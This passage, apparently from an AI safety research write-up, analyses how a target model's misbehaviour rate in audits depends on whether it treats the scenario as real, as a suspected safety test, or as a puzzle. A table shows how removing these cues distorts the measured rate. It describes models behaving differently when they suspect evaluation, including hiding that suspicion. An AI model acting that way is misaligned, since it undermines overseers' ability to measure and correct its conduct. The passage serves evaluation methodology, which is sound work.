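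Greater realism can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose a target misbehaves in 20% of runs when it treats the situation as real, 5% when it treats it as a possible safety test, and 50% when it treats it as a puzzle. Making the prompt realistic enough to be treated as real would then raise the rate from 5% to 20% or lower it from 50% to 20%, depending on how the target treated the original prompt.

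| Audit | Thinks it is real | Suspects a safety test | Sees a puzzle | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Without signs of a safety test | 80% | 0% | 20% | 26% |
| Without signs of a puzzle | 70% | 30% | 0% | 15.5% |
| Without either | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The original audit's measured rate is close to the true rate of 20% only because its two errors nearly cancel. Removing either kind of sign makes the audit more realistic but the measured rate less accurate. An investigator who can read the target's reasoning should therefore report a separate success rate for each interpretation. Runs in which the target is suspicious but doesn't say so will still be counted with runs in which it isn't suspicious.
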